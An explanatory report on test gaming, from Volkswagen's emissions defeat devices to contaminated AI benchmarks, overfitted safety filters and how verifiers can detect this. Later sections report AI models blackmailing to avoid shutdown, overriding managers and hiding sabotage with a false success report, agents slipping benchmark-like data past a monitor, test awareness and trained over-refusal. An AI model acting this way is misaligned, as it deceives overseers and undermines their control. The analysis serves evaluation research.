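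An unannounced cycle works well against software that looks for particular cycles. The car soon strays outside all the stored limits and switches to its road settings, so the tester can measure its real emissions. An unannounced cycle works less well against software that looks for signs of the laboratory. The steering wheel still stays straight when a new cycle is run on the same rollers, and a short cycle would end before Fiat's timer ran out. The tester has to vary how long the test lasts and where it takes place, as well as the speeds.

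Europe responded by adding a road test, Real Driving Emissions, which became binding for new models in 2017. A tester drives the car on public roads with a portable analyser. The trip must last between 90 and 120 minutes and include roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving, within limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. The manufacturer knows these limits but cannot tune the car to one exact route. The test does not cover driving outside the limits, but if they cover most real driving, the easiest way to prepare is to build a car that is clean in most conditions.

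The EU also began replacing its old laboratory cycle with the WLTP in 2017, with mixed results for carbon dioxide. The gap between official and real emissions fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then began to grow again. Data from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars show a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' own fuel records suggest a smaller but also rising gap of 11% to 12% over the same period.

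The gap was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on fuel or a charged battery. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official value, mainly because the test procedure assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do.

The new procedure made the official figures more accurate but did not make cars with combustion engines much cleaner. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average for new cars' carbon dioxide emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 1%. These figures do not show whether the road test reduced nitrogen oxides, because the test does not limit carbon dioxide.

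Contag and colleagues found that checks for European test cycles remained in Volkswagen software dated as late as October 2016, after the scandal broke. They did not establish that every version still changed a car's emissions.

### Why an AI model is harder to test unseen

The West Virginia researchers did not need Volkswagen's help. Anyone could buy or rent the cars, and the company could not tell which of the thousands on the road carried an analyser. The researchers also knew they were testing the product customers used.

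A verifier can best hide its tests from an AI developer when the model's weights are public. It can download the model and run probes on its own computers, where the developer will not see them. If the model is available only as an online service, the verifier can pose as a customer using an ordinary account. This may hide the verifier's identity, but the developer can still log the probes. The developer can also change the model at any time, whereas Volkswagen had to recall cars to change their software.

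The models that matter most to a rival state may not be on sale. To test an unreleased or military model, a verifier needs access from its owner, who therefore knows that a test is coming and controls the machine it runs on. Even if every probe is new, the owner can give the model stricter instructions for the inspection, so the test is closer to an emissions test on a dynamometer than to one on the road.

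The verifier would also lack some of the evidence that investigators had against Volkswagen. Contag and colleagues got copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's own repair portal and from car enthusiasts, and their program took less than two minutes on average to search each copy for stored test cycles. A verifier could not get a state's secret weights this way, and a neural network might not store its response to tests in a form that a simple search would find.

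Even strong evidence needs some means of enforcement. The road measurements were available in May 2014, but Volkswagen confessed only when regulators blocked the sale of its new cars. A state that finds a similar gap in a rival's AI model usually has no power to stop the rival from using it.

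## Rewritten AI benchmarks as evidence of test gaming

The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen by comparing a car's emissions in the official test with its emissions on the road. AI researchers can make a similar comparison when they suspect that a model has learned a public test. They write new questions that match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty, give the model both sets and compare the scores. A model that relies on skill alone should do about equally well on both, but one that has memorised the old questions, or practised for them too narrowly, should do worse on the new ones.

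Most of the careful measurements concern benchmarks, the standard public tests of ability in fields such as mathematics and programming. Researchers have since applied the method to safety tests, but the work on benchmarks shows most clearly what a gap in scores can prove.

### GSM1k

GSM8k is a benchmark of about 8,500 primary school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much of these scores came from models having already seen the questions. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. The researchers took the idea from a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and others, who had rebuilt two image recognition tests in the same way.

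Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team removed another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8k, because models tend to do worse with bigger numbers. Testing commercial models meant sending the problems to their developers, so the team kept a few finished problems in reserve.

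The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, also did about equally well on both sets, but this check is weak because such early models solve few problems in either set.

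The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k. The scores of several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also fell substantially. A model with a gap can still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

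The leading models of the time, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no gap. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that seeing the questions beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

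To look for a link with memorisation, the team also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test questions, since models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but there were exceptions. The basic version of Mixtral-8x22b assigned the questions the lowest probability of any model and the instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8k questions but showed almost no gap.

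Training aimed at a test can also produce a gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or trained several versions of a model and kept whichever scored best on it.

### How large a gap has to be

Two sets of questions will rarely produce exactly the same score, even for a clean model, because each set is only a sample of the questions that its writers could have asked. The standard error of the gap measures this random variation:

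standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's accuracy on the old and new questions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in each set. The GSM8k test set has 1,319 questions, and the new set has 1,205. For a model that gets 90% right on both, the standard error is √(0.09/1,319 + 0.09/1,205), or about 1.2 points. If the gap were due only to chance, it would be within about 2.3 points 95% of the time.

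The standard error is largest, at 2 points, for models that get about half the questions right. A drop of 1 or 2 points in a single model therefore means little, but a drop of 8 points is far too large to be luck. Phi-2's drop of 6 points is about three times the largest standard error, so it is also unlikely to be chance.

A verifier with a small bank of secret questions can detect only large gaps. The table assumes 90% accuracy and compares various numbers of new questions with the 1,319 old ones:

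| New questions | Standard error | Gap needed to rule out chance at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 points | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 300 | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,205 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |

With 50 new questions, a verifier could not reliably detect even the largest drop found with GSM1k. Adding more old questions would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the new ones. Altering old questions is more efficient than writing unrelated ones, because each new question can be compared with an old one of similar difficulty, which cancels out much of the random variation.

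### Coding benchmarks in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark it had released 18 months earlier. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to fix each one without seeing the test programs that check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty checks and contamination.

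The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the checks required details that the problem description left out, so they rejected correct fixes. One accepted a fix only if it contained a function with a particular name. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, which may explain why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the benchmark's overall error rate as relatively low. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, nonetheless carries the label "Flawed".

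Tests that require details missing from the problem description can expose contamination, since a model that passes them may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter that the description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter and correctly predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

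OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. Because all three models had seen at least some of the problems, the benchmark was no longer a fair way to compare them.

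OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The testing firm Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects, without adding the solutions to those projects. This removes one obvious source of contamination.

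In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and checks to match. Many AI agents scored much lower on the altered tasks, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese groups Xinxu AI and GAIR.

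The Chinese researchers then repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops are larger than any in GSM1k, but they were measured on far fewer tasks. The models attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same outcome, and success on the original did not predict success on the altered version, the standard errors would be about 6.9 points for DeepSeek and 6.3 for Kimi. DeepSeek's drop would then be about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Both assumptions are pessimistic, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller and the drops are probably real.

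### Hidden grading rules recalled by Kimi K3.1 Pro

A drop in score shows only that something about the new tasks made them harder for the model. What a model writes while it works can be more specific evidence. In November 2026 Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden checks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as though its instructions included them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that this happened in 23.3% of the model's attempts and in none of those by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. A model that had worked out the rule from the task should have followed the edited file.

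The replication found the same pattern at a lower rate. K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks and K3 in 1 of 63, with one attempt at each task. If the two models had the same underlying tendency, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to lead it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 for 6.

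In one task the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions did not limit each voice's range, but K3.1 Pro listed the ranges for all four voices that the hidden checks used. This example alone is not conclusive, because harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges and a model might supply them from general knowledge. An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and it could have mistaken some good guesses for recall. The comparison with K3 makes guessing a less likely explanation overall, because the older model could have made the same guesses but rarely did.

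The comparison also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro probably learned most of the hidden rules during its training after K3, although K3's six cases suggest that K3 may already have learned some of them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it had the same base and substantially more reinforcement learning. The audits do not show whether Moonshot used the checks deliberately.

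### Test questions recited from memory

The strongest evidence of contamination in 2026 came from base models, which have not yet been tuned as assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a question to answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers let four public base models keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

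The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had appeared in its input. They allowed differences in spacing and capitalization but not paraphrases. By this standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80.1% of the GSM8k test questions. It also leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science.

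They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

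ERNIE went from first place to last. The lower average understates its real ability, because a version that hadn't seen the leaked questions would still have solved some of them. On HumanEval, the adjustment cuts its score from 100% to under 4%. The 16.6-point drop in its average measures how much of the original score came from questions the model could recite, but it is little evidence that ERNIE is weaker than the other three models.

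A complete recitation has few innocent explanations, but the researchers identify one. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of that test.

The method can also miss contamination. HumanEval+ is an extended version of HumanEval, yet the method counted only 6.1% of it as leaked from ERNIE. This is probably because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions, so a recited HumanEval solution doesn't match them. The researchers warn that finding no leaked questions does not prove the training data was clean.

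This kind of audit is easiest when testers have the weights and can control how the model continues its text. A state trying to hide contamination could refuse that access or train the model not to recite test material.

### Contaminating models on purpose

These audits start from a finished model and try to infer what it trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with solutions to all 5,000 problems. They kept everything else about the training the same, so they could attribute any difference in scores to the copies.

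With ten copies or fewer, the models did hardly better than with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to about zero, the same as for clean models. The contaminated models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics that they could use on a slightly different problem.

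This result supports the use of rewritten questions because it shows that they can fully expose memorised answers. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could not solve such problems without memorising the answers. A capable model could solve some of the questions it had memorised, so rewording them would remove only part of its score. A hundred copies of the test would also have made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, a share that a frontier model would be unlikely to reach by accident. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model might need a much smaller share to benefit.

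Further training on fresh text after the exposure weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on other MATH problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models trained on few copies, but worsened them in models trained on many, because those models partly forgot what they had memorised. A developer could therefore contaminate a model early on and weaken the effect later, perhaps without knowing it had done either.

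Schaeffer and colleagues also found a possible way to detect memorisation without writing new questions. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A memorised solution has to come out word for word, so one random departure can ruin it, whereas a model that can solve the problem itself can often recover. The experiments did not test whether this method works on large models with real mathematical ability.

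### What else can produce a gap

Models may score lower on GSM1k because its questions are harder. The checks on GSM1k make this an unlikely explanation for a drop of 8 points, but they are not very precise. If we treat the annotators' results on the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference in problems solved is about 0.4, which is more than the difference itself, so the check could have missed a modest difference in difficulty in either direction. The comparison between models is better evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar scores on GSM8k and found that some scored lower on GSM1k while others did not, whereas harder questions should have lowered all their scores.

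The MaxxBench replication does not allow that comparison, since it covers only two models, and both scored lower. An extra requirement could make a task harder even for a programmer who had never seen the original. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test human programmers, or models known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE, on both versions.

A change in format or scoring can also create a gap between scores on the old and new questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much a model's score can depend on whether a question is multiple choice. Zhang's team avoided this problem by using the same instructions for both sets and having people read some of the answers that the scoring program might have misjudged. Schaeffer's team found that a widely used scoring program gave MATH's own reference solutions only about 70%. If a fault like that affects new questions more than old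 ones, a model will appear overfitted to the old questions even when it isn't.

A third possibility is that the model has a real but brittle skill. A coding agent that always names files a certain way may fail when a task asks for lowercase names, even if it has never seen the benchmark. Ordinary training with too little variety can cause this, but so can training aimed at the test, and the scores alone do not show which one did.

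If a model refuses harmful requests only in familiar wording, it is unsafe whatever the cause, and the verifier should trust its original benchmark score less. The verifier needs more evidence to accuse a rival of cheating, because a model trained honestly can also score lower on a rewritten benchmark. A model reciting test questions is stronger evidence, but it still does not prove intent, since popular benchmarks appear in many places on the web and a developer can train on them by accident.

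### Why a zero gap does not clear a model

A model that does equally well on old and new questions may still have trained on the old ones. If contamination adds 3 points to its score on the old questions and the new questions are 3 points easier, the two scores will be equal. The GSM1k problems may have been slightly easier than the originals, which could have hidden a small amount of overfitting.

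Averages can also hide differences between individual questions. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared a clean model with a contaminated one treated by methods meant to suppress its memorised answers. Suppose the treated model is 20 percentage points more likely than the clean one to solve half the questions, and 20 points less likely to solve the rest. Their averages are identical, although the models differ on every question. Hou and colleagues therefore estimate each model's chance of solving each question from repeated attempts, then average the absolute differences so that gains do not offset losses.

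The same thing could happen with a public safety test and its replica if the model improved on some types of harm and got worse on others. A verifier could look for this by altering each old probe and comparing the results for each pair, as MaxxBench allows. With two unrelated sets of questions, it could only compare averages, either overall or by category.

Contamination sometimes leaves no score gap because the model could have solved the questions without it. This may have been true of the leading models of 2024 on school arithmetic. If so, their good results on GSM1k would not carry over to tasks at the limit of their ability, where a remembered answer helps more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the strongest open models of 2026, still fell by 15.8 points on altered coding tasks.

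For a safety test, the more serious problem is that a faithful replica contains the same type of question as the original. If a developer has trained its model to refuse single harmful requests in English, the model may refuse new requests of that kind as reliably as the old ones. The gap between its scores on the two tests would then be zero, but the verifier would have learned nothing about how the model behaves in long conversations, in other languages or with access to tools. Matching the tests more closely isolates memorisation better but reveals less about training aimed at the type of question.

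### Whether private tests last longer

If contamination were the main reason that benchmarks lose their value, tests with private questions should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined this by measuring saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They collected results for 60 benchmarks, 56 of them public and 4 private, and calculated an index for each from the top five scores:

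saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

The index is close to 1 when the top scores are too similar to tell apart. It was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the questions does not appear to prevent saturation. A benchmark's age and number of questions were better predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less saturated, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

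Four private benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of all private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Private tests could saturate much more slowly or much faster than public ones, and this comparison would probably miss the difference. The selection may also have favoured unusual private tests. The researchers took a benchmark from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them, so a test that its owner rarely shared would have had little chance of entering the sample that way.

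The index also depends on how the researchers estimate random variation. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the actual number, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, they therefore use 20 questions and get an index of 0.95, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 400 would give 0.38, which counts as moderate. When they varied this choice across their sample, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but most benchmarks moved to a different category. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore less reliable than the ranking.

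Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. If the best models all score well on a test because they have mastered the task, the test no longer separates them, but its scores are still correct. A verifier would be glad to see every model reach the top score on a safety test for that reason. GSM1k, by contrast, could show that particular scores on a public test were too high, even though the best models did equally well on both tests.

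The study is still a reasonable warning against relying on secrecy alone, because keeping a test's questions hidden does not stop developers from training for it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger, replacing the hidden questions regularly, and setting rules in advance for when to retire a test.

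## New harmful prompts put to safety filters and models

Some models score lower on new arithmetic and programming questions than on public ones. The same may be true of safety tests, but it is harder to show, because a lower score could also mean that the new harmful prompts are harder to recognise than the old ones.

### Ten safety filters and 145 new prompts

A safety filter is a separate model that reads a request and decides whether to block it before the main model answers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters with public weights on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Young suspects that the filters had overfitted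 to public benchmarks, perhaps because their training data included those benchmarks, but accepts that the new prompts may have differed in other ways.

These drops are too large to be explained by chance. Each has a standard error of about 4 points, so Qwen3Guard's drop of 57 points is about 14 standard errors.

The two sets, however, contained very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points unrelated to overfitting.

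Young's totals allow a rough estimate of how the filters did on harmful prompts alone. He does not report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately, so the ranges below allow for every possible result on them.

| Filter | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
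| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as of the old ones, so its 26-point drop disappears. The three best filters still lost roughly 30 to 60 points.

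Much of that loss could be because the new prompts are harder to classify. Young phrased about half of them as research questions or business requests. One of the public prompts asks for a script that secretly uses someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a user who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. Another new prompt, which Young presents as hard to detect, asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A filter may well be right to allow that question.

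Error rates also differed widely between the public collections. Taken together, the filters misjudged 57% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that people had used on real chatbots. On JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, they misjudged between 9% and 28%, depending on the category. Both collections were public, so the type of request can probably change the error rate by about 30 points or more even when the prompts aren't secret.

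LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did not do worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the new prompts were not harder for every filter. But both were already poor at catching the public prompts, so their scores had less room to fall. The study is good evidence that filters with high scores on public prompts can miss disguised requests, but it does not show how much of those scores came from overfitting.

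A better-controlled experiment changes the wording but keeps the harmful content the same. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers and found that this alone made WildGuard-7B classify 38% of them as harmless. The filter's training data contained no refusals labelled as harmful.

### Training a model towards one safety benchmark

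Researchers can also look for overfitting by training a model towards one safety test and checking whether it improves on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to make small open models safer. The agents knew which benchmark would score their work, but the researchers did not show them its prompts. A monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data.

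Three teams of eight agents trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to resist harmful requests. Each team's score came from a single benchmark. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT.

Almost none of this improvement carried over to new benchmarks. On three refusal benchmarks that a team had not worked towards, its best method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar trial covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark, but it closed only 2% on one unseen benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another.

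Contamination is unlikely because of the monitor, so this is probably the effect of test-targeted training. The agents tried hundreds of methods and kept the ones that scored best, much as a developer might choose between versions of a model. Among the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, the researchers also caught ten in which the agent had built training data to imitate a benchmark's format while trying to get the data past the monitor.

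Using several benchmarks at once worked much better. When the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks with different sources and styles, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour studied. A verifier limited to public tests should use several varied ones, because training towards all of them is more likely to make a model safer in general.

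Even then, higher scores eventually stopped bringing more safety. Chen and colleagues checked some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates the harm. Before training, the model's rating for deception was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced it to 5.4, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7. This comparison covered only four methods for deception, and all the models had fewer than about seven billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

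### Refusing more to score higher

Chen's team rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods scored much better on safety. They closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the accepted methods, and 95% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

A developer can produce this effect by training on a single subject. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, such as requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation. Its average share of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks, none of them about politics, fell from 0.263 to 0.001, which looks like safety training that generalises very well.

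But the model had mostly learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous, including harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that use alarming words or touch on alarming subjects, and the share that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%.

A filter that blocks alarming words will pass a test that mixes requests for malware with everyday conversation. A test can catch such a filter only if its harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. A pair might be a request for a leaflet to frighten people away from voting and a question about how postal voting works.

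They tested two versions of the model on 1,539 of these pairs. One had trained on refusals alone, and the other had also trained on about 5,000 harmless prompts from similar pairs:

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Matched harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% | 59 points |
| Refusals and harmless prompts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 84 points |

A test of only harmful prompts would rank the refusals-only model higher, although that model is much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful half of the test still matters, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless half. Both halves also have to be secret. If the developer knows the harmless prompts, it can train the model to answer those and refuse everything else that looks similar.

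### Anthropic's training on near-copies of its own test

Refusal benchmarks mostly test what a model says, but Anthropic has published a similar experiment on what a model does when it has tools and some freedom to act. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, an example of what it calls agentic misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train such behaviour away and then checked the result with a different test.

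Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing its blackmail research, so the pretraining data could not have included that research.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), in which it resisted temptation. This reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%. When the training answers also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such material, it fell to about 1%.

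The researchers also ran an automated audit, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on the near-copies did not improve the model's results on this audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such interventions "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

Training worked better with very different data, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model had no tools and was never in a tempting situation. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct in the test scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and the misconduct rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

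A verifier who used only the known scenarios could not have told the two approaches apart, since both reduced misconduct to about 1%. Anthropic could tell them apart because it had a second test for other kinds of misconduct.

The company also used the near-copies to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the two models differ in many other ways. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. That is little reassurance about Haiku 4.5 itself, because the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test. Anthropic chose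 not to publish its full results on these scenarios when it was new for that reason.

These findings are fairly credible because they reflect badly on a method that Anthropic had used in its own products. But the audit is also Anthropic's, and a foreign verifier would have to take the company's word that it had not trained the model to do well on it. The blackmail scenarios are no longer fully held out, even for the advice data, because the researchers compared many training datasets by their scores on those scenarios. The audit is therefore better evidence than the scenarios that the advice data made the model safer.

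### New scenarios after the old ones were fixed

Researchers have since found other kinds of misconduct in models that pass the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented new situations and tested models from six developers in them. In one situation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to describe its own internal states. Its managers have overruled it, and the experiment is about to start.

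Claude Opus 4.8 interfered with the experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20. Both reported the interference to the team every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one case it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully.

A perfect score on the blackmail test therefore did not mean that a model would respect its managers' decisions in general. But these results do not show that the Claude models had overfitted to the blackmail test, because the new scenario involves a different temptation and models might have behaved the same way in it before any training against blackmail. Lynch and colleagues also searched for situations that would produce misconduct, working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their rates are weak evidence of how often models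 misbehave in normal use or which model is safest. With only 20 runs, a result of 5 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 47%.

### Training that weakens other tests

Developers often call a test held-out because its prompts differ from the training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a statistical check of that difference. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish training prompts from test prompts, then measured how often it could correctly tell which was which in a random pair with one prompt from each group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right at least 96% of the time on each of three safety benchmarks, but only about 50% of the time when both groups of prompts came from the training data.

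The test prompts were therefore clearly different from the training prompts, and the safety training carried over to them. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2% of the training prompts, yet the share of harmful answers on that subject fell from 24% to 4%. A verifier could use the same check to reject a test that was too close to the training data, but only if the developer handed over that data honestly.

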